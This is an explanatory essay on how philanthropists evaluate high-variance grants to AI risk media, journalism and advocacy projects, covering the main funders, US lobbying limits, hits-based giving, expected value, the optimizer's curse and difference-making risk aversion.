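# Evaluating High-Variance Grants to AI Risk Advocacy and Media Projects

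## What are these grants, and who makes them?

Philanthropists who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) spend most of their money on research and training, but some of it goes to publicity, such as YouTube channels, podcasts, books, documentaries, newsroom fellowships, advertising campaigns and protests. A video series may reach almost nobody, or it may reach millions of people and lead a few of them into new careers. A clumsy campaign can turn its audience against the cause. A grant is *high-variance* when its possible outcomes range from no effect or harm to very large success. Funders make these grants knowingly because they expect a few successes to make up for many failures.

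Most of these funders use "AI risk" to mean something larger than a biased hiring algorithm or a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. The biggest of them, a US organisation called Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until late 2025), focuses on "transformative" AI. Its *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* defines this as progress that would change human civilisation at least as much as the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions did. In its call for AI governance proposals, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Coefficient includes the permanent disempowerment or extinction of humanity by misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers never intended, among the extreme outcomes it hopes to prevent. It concedes there that scientists still debate the nature and extent of these risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator*,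 which pays online creators, also covers loss of control, along with the concentration of power in large technology companies and the effects of AI on work.

Nobody has yet observed the kind of AI catastrophe these grants aim to prevent, so evaluators cannot judge a grant by whether it averted one. They have to rely on earlier signs of influence, such as audience size, changed opinions and new laws.

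### Three kinds of project

Media content, such as a video, podcast, book or film, carries a message directly to an audience. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Narrative Project* (2026) is a $250,000 grant to a project under Romain Vakilitabar that encourages storytellers to cover AI safety in mass media. The funder of a grant like this knows roughly what message it is paying for and can often count the people who saw it.

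Journalism grants pay reporters but leave editorial decisions to them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $783,000 for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which runs fellowships and reporting grants. This includes a $200,000 matching pledge, which the donor pays only as other donors give. Critics question whether reporters who take such money can stay independent.

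Advocacy means trying to get people to do something, such as pass a law, sign a statement or march. The same 2025 round included $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which presses for AI safety legislation in Washington, and $516,000 for Encode, which campaigns for AI laws. At the low end, small donors pay people to organise street protests for a pause in AI development.

These labels describe the recipients better than they describe what the grants pay for. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists its awards to Tarbell, Encode and the Action Fund as "general support", so each recipient can spend the money on salaries, rent or anything else within its mission. An evaluator who wants to know what $772,000 of advocacy achieved first has to decide which of the Action Fund's activities the money paid for, and there may be no correct answer.

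### The lobbying rule

US tax law affects which advocacy grants are possible. Most American charities have their status under section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code, which lets donors deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, a charity must stay out of election campaigns entirely, and lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of its activities.

The statute does not define "substantial". Since 1976 a charity has been able to choose a numerical test instead, which lets it spend on lobbying up to 20% of its first $500,000 of charitable spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with a ceiling of $1 million a year. Only a quarter of that allowance may go to "grassroots" lobbying, which means urging the public to press legislators. A charity that spends $2 million a year can spend $250,000 of it on lobbying (100,000 + 75,000 + 50,000 + 25,000),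 of which at most $62,500 can be grassroots.

Legally, lobbying covers only attempts to influence specific legislation, so a charity can spend its whole budget on a documentary about the dangers of AI without any of it counting toward the lobbying limit. If the film ends by asking viewers to call their senators about a named bill, the cost starts to count toward the smaller limit on grassroots lobbying.

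Private foundations owe a penalty tax on money they earmark for lobbying, but they may give general support to a public charity that then lobbies within its own allowance. Social welfare organisations, which fall under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, may lobby without limit, but their donors cannot deduct their gifts. Some groups therefore run both a charity and a social welfare organisation. The Center for AI Safety, a research charity, received a recommendation of $289,000 in the same 2025 round in which its separate Action Fund received $772,000.

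### The funders

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest of these funders. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, counts about $400 million of that as AI safety giving, spread over 226 public grants. Its guess for AI safety giving in 2026 is $1 billion. That guess warrants caution, because Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in March that AI giving might not rise dramatically this year, as staff might put their time into founding new organisations.

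Research accounts for much of the recent growth. Coefficient's technical AI safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Media projects apply through its open call for "capacity-building", which covers books, newsletters, podcasts, YouTube videos, documentaries, training courses and events. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026), a notice to the university's researchers, puts the average grant under that programme at around $300,000, often over several years. As an example of a documentary it might fund, Coefficient describes one that presents thoughtful cases for and against the possibility of AI systems that scheme against their makers.

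The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank founded in 2014, supports the same formats as Coefficient, but it wants to raise alarm and give reasons for it, while Coefficient's call is for informed discussion. FLI's description of its accelerator for creators opens with AI companies "recklessly racing", and FLI looks for people with an existing following who will bring the dangers to new audiences. Since September 2026 it has prioritized content about the replacement of human workers, harmful incidents and loss of control. It requires the creators to disclose its support. An evaluator who scored both funders' grantees by how worried viewers became would misjudge Coefficient's.

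FLI also campaigns in its own name, which few grantmakers are independent enough to do. Its independence rests on a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Longterm Wiki puts the gift at $665.8 million, but it is a secondary source and therefore weak support for such an exact figure. The value of a large cryptocurrency holding also depends heavily on when the owner sells.

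The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. It works in rounds, with a panel of outside evaluators advising on each application. In 2025 the recommendations came to $34.33 million, well above the organisers' estimate of $10–20 million. The awards to Tarbell, Encode and the Action Fund make up about 6% of that total. The share for journalism and advocacy rises to about 11% if it includes the $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI and publicises the results. For 2026 SFF plans to give $20–40 million. The organisers expected $10–20 million of it to go through the main track, with results due in September, according to the *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*.

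Smaller projects long relied on the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* reports that the LTFF made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, worth just under $35 million in total, or a little over $40,000 each on average. The fund no longer accepts applications or donations, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one of the departing managers gives several reasons, including better uses of the managers' time. Another reason is that the grants this manager found most exciting, including some for work close to policy and non-partisan advocacy, often carried the most legal risk for the host charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism.

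About $0.9 million of LTFF's remaining money goes to its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which expects most grants to stay below $150,000. About $2.8 million more goes to existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new joint funding programme that includes Tallinn, Moskovitz and others. Lightcone Commons can fund individuals, companies and 501(c)(4) organisations, and expects to give out $15–25 million in its first round.

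Manifund, which Austin Chen founded in 2023, is an open website where applicants post projects and anyone can read the decisions. It distributes part of its money through regranting, in which a donor gives a budget to chosen individuals, who make grants on their own judgement. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists $6 million over 234 grants in 2025, or roughly $26,000 a grant, and forecasts about the same for 2026.

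Humanity AI's priorities differ somewhat from those of the other funders. It is a coalition of ten US foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Omidyar Network, which announced it in October 2025 and pledged $500 million over five years. It is concerned with democracy, workers' rights, education, journalism and who gets a say over AI, and catastrophe is at most a small part of its focus. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes the first awards, which include $8 million for 12 organisations and another $10 million for an open call. The Pulitzer Center received $500,000 to help journalists around the world report on AI. That grant looks much like SFF's grant to Tarbell, although the two funders would probably disagree about which stories matter most.

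### From wariness to advertising

For most of the 2010s, funders of AI safety work avoided outreach to the general public. They worried about fidelity, meaning how accurately an idea is passed on. A careful argument about misaligned goals might reach newspaper readers as a story about killer robots. Serious researchers might then shun the subject, and such a first impression is hard to undo.

Coefficient entered the field in 2015 and, as Berger recalls, mainly supported talent pipelines and young research centres. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that this earlier strategy placed people in AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

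There were exceptions. The Future of Life Institute produced two short films about autonomous weapons and claims more than 75 million combined views for them. In April 2019 LTFF recommended $39,000 for Robert Miles, who explains AI safety research on YouTube, and other small grants followed. By 2021 Open Philanthropy had an open call for outreach projects, which the capacity-building programme later partly replaced.

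The scale changed after 2023. That spring FLI published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause training its most powerful systems for at least six months. It drew more than 30,000 signatures, according to an AFP report in TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. The laboratories did not pause, but the letter showed that the subject could hold public attention. A supporter of one new campaign group, whose account held $2,073.24 at the time, soon declared in *An update on the Campaign for AI Safety dot org* that the question of whether to do mass outreach "is over".

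FLI launched "Protect What's Human", which has a far larger budget, on 9 February 2026. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the campaign "could spend up to $8 million", beginning with a six- to seven-figure sum in each of Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. News reports called this an $8 million campaign, but the figure is a ceiling, and FLI does not appear to have published what it spent. The campaign is not strictly a grant, since FLI pays for its own adverts, but it raises the same questions about what the money buys.

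The adverts mostly concern children and work. Combs, in *Protect what's human*, reported that one asks whether the next generation will grow up with real friends and teachers, and another praises the hands that built America. The closing text, "Protect what's human, regulate AI", names no bill, so it would probably fall outside the legal definition of lobbying. None of the lines that Combs and Hardin quote mentions extinction. Leaving it out makes sense because the public ranks existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI, below job losses and harm to human relationships, according to the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing professionals who work on AI safety.

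Funders once feared that the media would change their message before it reached the public, but here a funder itself chose the more popular message. FLI does oppose the replacement of workers, so the message is sincere. Still, someone who comes to favour rules on chatbots for teenagers may have no opinion about limits on the most powerful systems, and the campaign's value for reducing catastrophic risk depends on how far support for such rules leads to support for those limits.

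No measurement of the adverts' effect seems to be public as of October 2026. FLI surveyed 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February, ten days after the launch, and published the results with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). More than eight in ten backed human oversight of AI. But a single national poll can't show the effect of a campaign running in five states. Estimating that effect would require a comparison, for instance between voters in those states and similar voters elsewhere, before and after the adverts ran.

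### Four ideas for judging a grant

A *theory of change* is the stated chain of steps by which a project is meant to reach its goal. The FLI campaign's theory is that voters will see the adverts, care more about AI, and let candidates know. Legislators will then pass rules that make AI safer. If any step fails, the campaign won't reach its goal, however well the earlier steps went.

*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant. If you remind a friend about her dentist's appointment, but she would have turned up on time anyway because it was in her calendar, your reminder had no impact. Similarly, a state that regulates AI after an advertising campaign may have been about to do so already.

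*Expected value* is the sum of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A raffle ticket with one chance in a hundred of winning $150 has an expected value of $1.50 (0.01 × $150 + 0.99 × $0). At a price of $1, it is a good buy on average, even though 99 buyers in 100 lose their dollar. Grants are harder to evaluate because the odds are unknown and funders have to estimate them.

*Variance* measures how far the outcomes lie from that average. Suppose the train to work always takes 40 minutes, while the drive takes 20 minutes on a clear day and 60 on a bad one, equally often. Both average 40 minutes, but the train's variance is zero and the drive's is ½ × (20 − 40)² + ½ × (60 − 40)² = 400, in squared minutes. Media and advocacy grants are more like the drive, except that their outcomes are lopsided, with most near zero and a few very far from it. A high variance doesn't show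 whether those few are good or bad, because a campaign that makes AI safety look foolish, or sets one political party against it, adds to the variance just as a great success does.

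## Why accept that most of these grants will fail?

The usual defence of accepting such odds comes from a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky, who then approved grants with Cari Tuna at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky was willing to fund work that was "more than 90% likely to fail" if its expected value was high enough. He suspected that philanthropy is a "hits business", in which a few enormous successes, or *hits*, do most of the good and make up for many failures. Funders call making grants on this basis *hits-based giving*.

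The essay is about philanthropy in general and mentions AI only in passing. Its four premises don't all hold equally well for AI documentaries and campaigns.

### The argument for hits

Karnofsky judged grants by their expected value. He compared a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths with a $1 million grant that had a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Each prevents 500 deaths on average, so he considered them equally promising. Judging grants this way is not in itself a reason to prefer risky ones, since a funder could do so and still spend everything on a safer option such as mosquito nets.

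The case for accepting many failures rests on the claim that a few grants do most of the good. In a room of 100 people, the tallest adds little more than anyone else to their combined height, but a billionaire would probably own nearly all of their combined wealth. Statisticians call a distribution like that of wealth *heavy-tailed*. If the good done by grants is heavy-tailed too, a funder who refuses every long shot will probably miss the few grants that do the most good.

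Karnofsky supported this with historical examples. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, a rise in crop yields that by a common estimate saved over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick, according to the writer Jonathan Eig, alone funded crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors spent heavily on long-term projects in American law with no way of predicting success, and the political scientist Steven Teles argues that they profoundly changed the legal profession.

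Another premise is that philanthropists can bear losses that other institutions can't. Governments have to explain failed spending to voters, and companies to shareholders. A foundation can pay for nine failures to find one success, and it can wait decades for the result.

Karnofsky also expected unconventional ideas to be underfunded. If an idea has strong evidence, expert support and wide appeal, someone has probably funded it already, so the best remaining opportunities will often look strange or poorly supported. He therefore didn't require strong evidence or expert agreement before making a grant, and he didn't try to avoid controversy.

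That last premise fits the Long-Term Future Fund's early support for Robert Miles's videos, but it fits a new AI documentary less well. Several large funders now invite proposals for films and videos, so a filmmaker they have all turned down may have a bad idea rather than a neglected one. The Open Philanthropy essay warns that a funder who looks for exciting projects that nobody else supports may end up with the ones that others rejected for good reasons.

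Philanthropists don't answer to voters or shareholders, so they can fund good ideas that the public would reject, but they also lack a check on bad ones.

### What Coefficient changed

Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, a later, shorter version of the essay, keeps the four premises but applies them more cautiously. Coefficient now suspects that its models and intuitions are more often optimistic than pessimistic, and accepts that failed high-risk bets can have real downsides. Uncertainty can therefore be "a practical reason to favor lower-risk opportunities", even when a riskier grant has a high expected value in theory.

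This is a significant admission, but it is consistent with using expected value. If staff overestimate risky grants more than safe ones, correcting for that is part of calculating expected value properly. A risky grant that looks twice as good as a safe one may be worse.

The later version also changes what results to expect from a typical grant. In 2016 Karnofsky described backing many failures for each success. Coefficient Giving now expects some grants to have no impact, many to do about as well as predicted, and a few to do a disproportionate share of the good. It won't fund a project if it isn't sure what success would look like. It also looks for projects whose worst case is "acceptable", whereas Karnofsky used the worst case mainly to decide how much caution and investigation a project needed.

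The polio vaccine, which the March of Dimes helped fund, has also replaced the conservative legal movement as a historical example. That movement was the closest of the original three examples to AI advocacy because it was the only one mainly about changing people's minds.

Coefficient counts two advocacy efforts among its successes. It was the first major funder of the "Yes In My Backyard" movement, which campaigns for laws that make it easier to build homes. It also paid for campaigns that won promises from more than 2,700 companies to stop using eggs from caged hens, which it says improve the lives of over 250 million birds a year. But when it supported advocacy for pandemic preparedness after COVID-19, most of the government funding the advocates wanted never came, despite early momentum.

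The pandemic grants are probably the best comparison for AI risk advocacy, since in both cases advocates ask a government to spend effort on a disaster that may not happen soon. Hen welfare campaigners, by contrast, could name a company, demand a specific promise and see whether the company made it.

### Twenty grants of $100,000

Suppose a funder makes 20 grants of $100,000 to media projects, and each has a 5% chance of producing a benefit worth $5 million. Each grant has an expected benefit of 0.05 × $5 million = $250,000, or 2.5 times its cost. The portfolio costs $2 million and has an expected benefit of $5 million.

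The chance that all 20 grants fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. There is a 38% chance of exactly one hit and a 26% chance of two or more. So a funder with an excellent strategy would still get no hits from its $2 million more than a third of the time. In the other 64% of cases it comes out ahead, because a single hit is worth more than the cost of all 20 grants.

A larger portfolio is more likely to include at least one hit. The funder would need 59 grants for a 95% chance of at least one, and with 100 grants the chance of no hits falls to 0.6%. A donor who can afford only two grants has a 90% chance of seeing both fail. The expected return is 2.5 times the cost regardless of portfolio size, so the only benefit of a larger portfolio is that it makes it easier for the funder to keep going when grants fail.

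These figures assume that each grant succeeds or fails independently, which is unlikely for projects that all depend on public interest in AI. Suppose that half the time the public is receptive and each grant has a 10% chance of succeeding, and the other half the public is not receptive and every grant fails. Each grant still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that all 20 fail rises to 56% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9²⁰). A portfolio of 20 documentaries that rely on the same theory of change is therefore less diversified than it seems.

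The answer also depends heavily on the 5% chance of a hit. At 2%, the grants would only break even. No funder can estimate the chance precisely enough to tell 2% from 5%, and the results of 20 grants would hardly help, because all 20 would often fail at either rate.

### When a grant can do harm

In the example so far, the worst outcome is that the money achieves nothing. Suppose each grant also has a 2% chance of doing $10 million worth of harm. The expected harm is $200,000 per grant, which reduces the expected net benefit from $250,000 to $50,000. The funder then spends $2 million for an expected net benefit of $1 million, even though each grant is more than twice as likely to succeed as to do harm.

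With these numbers, the grants aren't worth their cost if the chance of harm exceeds 1.5%. Above 2.5%, the projects do more harm than good on average, so the funder shouldn't support them even if they were free.

Careful vetting can therefore be worth the money even when most projects are harmless. If an extra $10,000 of checking reduced the chance of a $10 million harm from 2% to 1%, it would prevent $100,000 of expected harm per grant. Vetting matters more when many funders consider the same project, because one overoptimistic funder may be enough for it to go ahead.

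Nobody has good estimates of how often AI advocacy and media do harm. Other fields provide useful evidence about some kinds of harm, but the evidence about others is little more than anecdote.

A campaign can polarise an issue by associating it with one political party, so that the other party's supporters turn against it. Climate change is the usual example. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2021) found that Republican voters in the US seem to have become more sceptical about climate change partly in reaction to Democratic politicians, whose messages were prominent in the news. This is evidence that the wrong messenger can polarise an issue, although it concerns politicians rather than charities or filmmakers. AI doesn't seem to have split voters in the same way yet. Support for human oversight in the Future of Life Institute's February poll was high enough that it almost certainly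 came from voters in both parties. But "human oversight" is easy to agree with, and a specific bill might divide people much more.

A grant can fail because its message gets garbled, and funders once feared killer-robot headlines for this reason. Research on health news suggests that much of the distortion starts before a journalist gets involved. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared British universities' press releases with the resulting news stories. When a press release exaggerated its health advice, 58% of the stories did so too, compared with 17% when it didn't. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration. If they did, funders could help prevent it, because they have far more influence over a grantee's press release than over a newspaper.

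A warning that AI could become enormously powerful may also make people want to build or fund it. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI catastrophe, had done more than anyone else to accelerate the arrival of human-level AI. Altman credited him with interesting many people in the subject, helping the AI company DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. This is one man's account, and he may have been partly teasing, but he was there. The effect is probably much smaller today, because investors already know that AI might be powerful.

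Failed advocacy could also discredit later efforts. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) found in experiments that extreme protest tactics, such as blocking roads, reduced support for the movements that used them. But *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) found that a radical group can increase support for a moderate group in the same movement. A badly judged AI protest might therefore hurt the protesters but help more moderate groups, such as think tanks. Neither paper tests what happens when a movement predicts a disaster that doesn't arrive on time, which may be the greater danger for people who warn about AI.

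Since nobody knows the true probabilities, Coefficient Giving's test of whether the worst case is acceptable is a sensible substitute for calculating them. The test is hard to apply strictly because almost any campaign could polarise its audience, so a funder still has to decide which bad outcomes are plausible enough to count.

### Are the famous successes a fair sample?

The Green Revolution and the pill show that long shots can succeed, but not how often they do. People write books about the philanthropist who funded the pill and forget those whose research projects led nowhere. Judging a strategy only by its successes is an error called *survivorship bias*. Funding long shots was a superb strategy if each success came with 20 failures of similar cost, but it may have been a poor one if each came with 20,000.

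Karnofsky mentioned the problem in a footnote to the Open Philanthropy essay. He replied that he hadn't drawn his examples from a huge number of possibilities. He thought most of these philanthropists would have appeared, even before their famous gifts, on a fairly short list of the most prominent ones interested in their issue.

If only a few dozen philanthropists were serious about an issue and one of them changed the world, the odds can't have been hopeless. But a large foundation makes thousands of grants, so even a few funders may have made a very large number of attempts. Karnofsky also chose his examples after he knew how they had turned out. A fairer test would add up the results of every grant that a foundation made in, say, 1950.

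Using these examples also assumes that the funders deserve the credit. The Ford Foundation and several governments paid for Green Revolution research too, and better crops might have arrived later without Rockefeller's money. Bringing them forward by ten years would still have been an extraordinary achievement, but Rockefeller's money would then have saved far fewer than a billion lives. Karnofsky qualified his claim, writing that the stories would support his view "if accurate" and that he had picked them for the size of their impact rather than for whether it was positive.

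The polio vaccine is also an awkward addition, because the March of Dimes, which funded its development, raised much of its money from ordinary people through huge public appeals. It had to persuade a wide audience, which philanthropists supposedly don't have to do.

Finally, most of these hits were inventions. A vaccine keeps working after its discovery, and anyone with the recipe can make more of it. Videos are also easy to copy, so a few of them plausibly get most of the views, but the good they do may not be equally concentrated. A video that reaches a dozen legislators might do more good than one with 100 times the audience.

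### Venture capital without a price

Karnofsky compared hits-based giving to venture capital, in which investors buy shares in many young companies and expect most of their profit to come from a few. According to figures from Horsley Bridge, a firm that invests in venture funds, about a fifth of the deals made by the most successful funds produced around 90% of their returns. Those funds also lost money on a larger share of their deals than funds with middling returns did, so a high failure rate isn't necessarily a sign of bad judgement.

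The figures are less helpful for deciding whether to copy the strategy. They group the funds by how well they did, so the top group is bound to contain the biggest wins, whether these came from skill or luck. A philanthropist who copies the failure rate without the skill will have more failures without the big wins to make up for them.

A documentary's effect on AI policy also has no market price. A venture investor eventually finds out what a company is worth, because someone either buys the shares or refuses to. The funder of a documentary has to estimate its value, often using the same theory of change that led it to fund the film. If that theory is wrong, the funder may count the film as a success for years.

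An investor who owns a tenth of a successful company gets a tenth of its value, even if other investors would have bought the same shares. But a philanthropist who pays for a successful film has little counterfactual impact if others would have funded it anyway.

Venture investors and donors also differ in how much they can lose. A shareholder in a chemical company can lose only what they paid for the shares, even if the company poisons a river. A donor who wants to do good has to count the damage to the river as a loss too. This makes venture capital a misleading guide to funding any project with a serious chance of doing harm.

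The Open Philanthropy essay argues that a hits-based approach suits philanthropy even better than venture investing, since philanthropists don't need to make a profit. This does let philanthropists wait longer for results. But the need for profit also makes venture investors give up on failing companies, and philanthropists need some other way to make themselves stop funding failing projects. Coefficient Giving asks its grant investigators to forecast a grant's chance of success and then tracks those forecasts. This works well for questions like whether a channel will reach a million subscribers by June, but much less well for whether the channel made an AI catastrophe less likely.

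### The optimizer's curse

Even if a funder's estimates are correct on average, the grants it chooses will tend to do worse than predicted. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens because choosing the options with the highest estimates favors those that have been overestimated.

Imagine 20 proposals that are all equally good. The funder doesn't know this, and its estimates differ only because of errors. When it picks the proposal with the highest estimate, it picks the one with the largest error in its favour. If the errors follow a bell curve, the winning estimate will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations too high. (The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so the drive to work in the earlier example has a standard deviation of 20 minutes.)

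The optimizer's curse is weaker when proposals differ in quality, because the best one then often wins on merit. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options. When the options were equal, the chosen one fell short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations. When each option was one standard deviation better than the next, the simulated decision-maker chose correctly 73% of the time, and the shortfall was 0.54 standard deviations. The 2006 paper reported that last figure as 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

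A funder can correct for the curse by combining each estimate with a *prior*, meaning what it would have expected from a proposal of this kind before studying the details. GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) gives a formula for doing so. GiveWell is a charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded, and he wrote the post five years before his essay on hits. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. When the prior and the errors both follow bell curves, the corrected estimate is an average of the two, with each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

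corrected estimate = (prior mean ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance)

Suppose a funder measures every proposal in multiples of its *funding bar*, the lowest expected return per dollar at which it will make a grant. It expects a typical proposal to be worth 1, with a standard deviation of 1. Its staff estimate that a new podcast is worth 5, with a standard deviation of 2. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its variance gives a corrected estimate of (1 ÷ 1 + 5 ÷ 4) ÷ (1 ÷ 1 + 1 ÷ 4) = 2.25 ÷ 1.25 = 1.8. The podcast is still worth funding, but its estimated advantage over the bar has fallen from 4 to 0.8.

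Suppose the funder could instead expand a training course with a long record. Staff estimate that this is worth only 3, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The corrected estimate is (1 ÷ 1 + 3 ÷ 0.25) ÷ (1 ÷ 1 + 1 ÷ 0.25) = 13 ÷ 5 = 2.6. The course now ranks above the podcast, although its original estimate was lower. In a case like this, a funder who cares only about expected value should choose the safer grant.

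If the estimates for the podcast and the course were equally rough, the correction would shrink both by the same proportion and leave their order unchanged. A commenter on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* similarly suggests that the curse matters most when the reliability of estimates varies a lot between options. The commenter's example is that people are much less certain about the value of AI safety research than about the short-term benefits of giving poor people cash.

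Rough estimates are different from risky outcomes, though the two often go together. A raffle ticket has a very uncertain outcome, but anyone who knows the number of tickets and the prize can calculate its expected value exactly, so the estimate needs no correction. An AI documentary is also risky, but nobody knows its odds of success, so any estimate of its expected value is rough.

Estimates of a grant's cost-effectiveness can be far off even when the evidence is good. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) discusses a grant that turned out to be twice as cost-effective as staff had predicted, and researcher Alex Cohen concludes that GiveWell's estimates are "pretty noisy". If estimates for programmes with measurable results can be off by a factor of two, estimates for AI media projects could easily be off by a factor of ten.

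GiveWell also applies the formula to extreme claims. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and somebody claims that an action is worth X, with an error whose standard deviation is also X. The corrected value is X ÷ (X² + 1), so a claim of 2 is worth 0.4 after the correction, but a claim of 10 is worth only about 0.1. Bigger promises deserve less weight when the uncertainty grows as fast as the claim. This warning is useful when a funder hears that a documentary is worth almost any price because it has a tiny chance of saving humanity.

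The correction has two serious difficulties. The first is choosing the prior. The typical AI podcast might be worth much less than the funding bar, and the corrected estimate is sensitive to this. With a prior mean of 0.5 instead of 1, a rough estimate of 2 shrinks to 0.8, so a proposal that seemed twice as good as necessary falls below the bar. A funder could base the prior on past podcasts, AI safety grants or charity in general, and GiveWell concedes that the right comparison is unclear.

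The other difficulty is that a bell curve makes hits almost impossible. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, a grant worth ten times the bar should practically never occur. A supporter of hits-based giving can fairly object that choosing a bell curve assumes the conclusion. If very good grants are more common than the curve implies, a high estimate deserves more trust.

But the errors may be heavy-tailed too. An estimate for a documentary might multiply the number of viewers by the share who change their minds and by the effect on policy, so errors in those numbers multiply too. GiveWell notes that the same formula can be applied to the logarithms of the numbers, which suits errors that multiply. The highest estimates may then still shrink sharply, even when the prior allows for hits. If the prior's typical value is 1 and the estimate again gets a weight of 20%, an estimate of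 5 shrinks to about 1.4 (5 to the power of 0.2), and an estimate of 100 shrinks to about 2.5.

In 2011 Karnofsky generally preferred strong evidence that a donation would do a lot of good to weak evidence that it would do far more. By 2016 he was applying very different principles at Open Philanthropy. The two views are compatible if the funder's staff know a field so well that their judgement is better than the published evidence. However, the Open Philanthropy essay describes the ideal opportunity as one where a trusted staff member is very excited about somebody whose approach few others appreciate. Sometimes that staff member has seen what everyone else missed, but sometimes they have just made a larger error than anyone else.

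### Wanting to make the difference oneself

Some donors would refuse a long shot even if they fully trusted the estimate, because they want to be confident that they personally did some good. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) call this *difference-making risk aversion* in *On the desire to make a difference*. They argue that it conflicts with pure benevolence, meaning the desire for the world to be better, whoever deserves the credit.

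Wanting to avoid risk to the world is a separate attitude, and it can have the opposite effect. Someone who dreads a catastrophe might pay to make it slightly less likely, just as a homeowner pays for fire insurance. Yet the payment will almost certainly make no difference. Greaves explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours that humanity will either go extinct prematurely or it won't, and the chance that one person's contribution changes the outcome is minuscule. A donor who mainly wants to have made some difference should therefore avoid work on extinction.

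Greaves and colleagues use a coin toss to show the conflict with benevolence. The table below gives the total goodness of the world for each option, with a bonus of 1 for option B.

| Choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 21 |

Option A gives equal chances of a world worth 10 and a world worth 20. Option B gives equal chances of 10 and 21, so it is clearly better for the world. But compared with doing nothing, option A always improves things by 10, while option B improves them by either 0 or 21. A donor who badly wants to make a difference will choose A, even though its prospects are worse for everyone else.

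The problem can get worse when several donors act this way. In another of Greaves and colleagues' examples, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. Each safe project saves two lives but does a small amount of harm. Each risky project saves either four lives or none, and exactly one of the two will succeed. If both choose the risky project, they are certain to save four lives and do no harm. If each wants to be sure of his own contribution, both choose the safe project, and they also save four lives but do some harm.

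Unknown odds can cause the same trouble as known risks. Suppose one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, while another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Two donors each choose an urn, and someone draws one ball from each urn. One donor wins if the ball from her urn is black, and the other wins if the ball from hers is red. A win saves 10 lives with the first urn and 11 with the second. Many people prefer the urn whose odds they know. But if both donors choose the unknown urn, exactly one of them wins, so they are certain to save 11 lives, instead of the 10 they would save if both chose the first urn. AI media grants are much more like the unknown urn, and a funder who avoids them only because nobody can state the odds may be making the same mistake.

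Greaves and colleagues suggest that donors who want to make a difference may really want their own lives to be meaningful, which is understandable but isn't the same as wanting to help. They don't claim that it is wrong to want to make a difference. *Better difference-making views* replies that a modified version of the attitude can avoid these problems. One modification ranks each option's outcomes from worst to best, then compares worst with worst and best with best, regardless of which side of the coin produces them. In the table, the worst outcomes of A and B are both 10 better than the worst outcome of doing nothing. The best outcome is 10 better with A and 11 better with B, so the donor chooses B after all.

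Some philosophers also deny that a rational person must maximise expected value. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* examines which causes donors should support if it can be reasonable to avoid risk or to dislike unknown odds. If those philosophers are right, Karnofsky's two grants that each prevent 500 deaths on average needn't be equally good.

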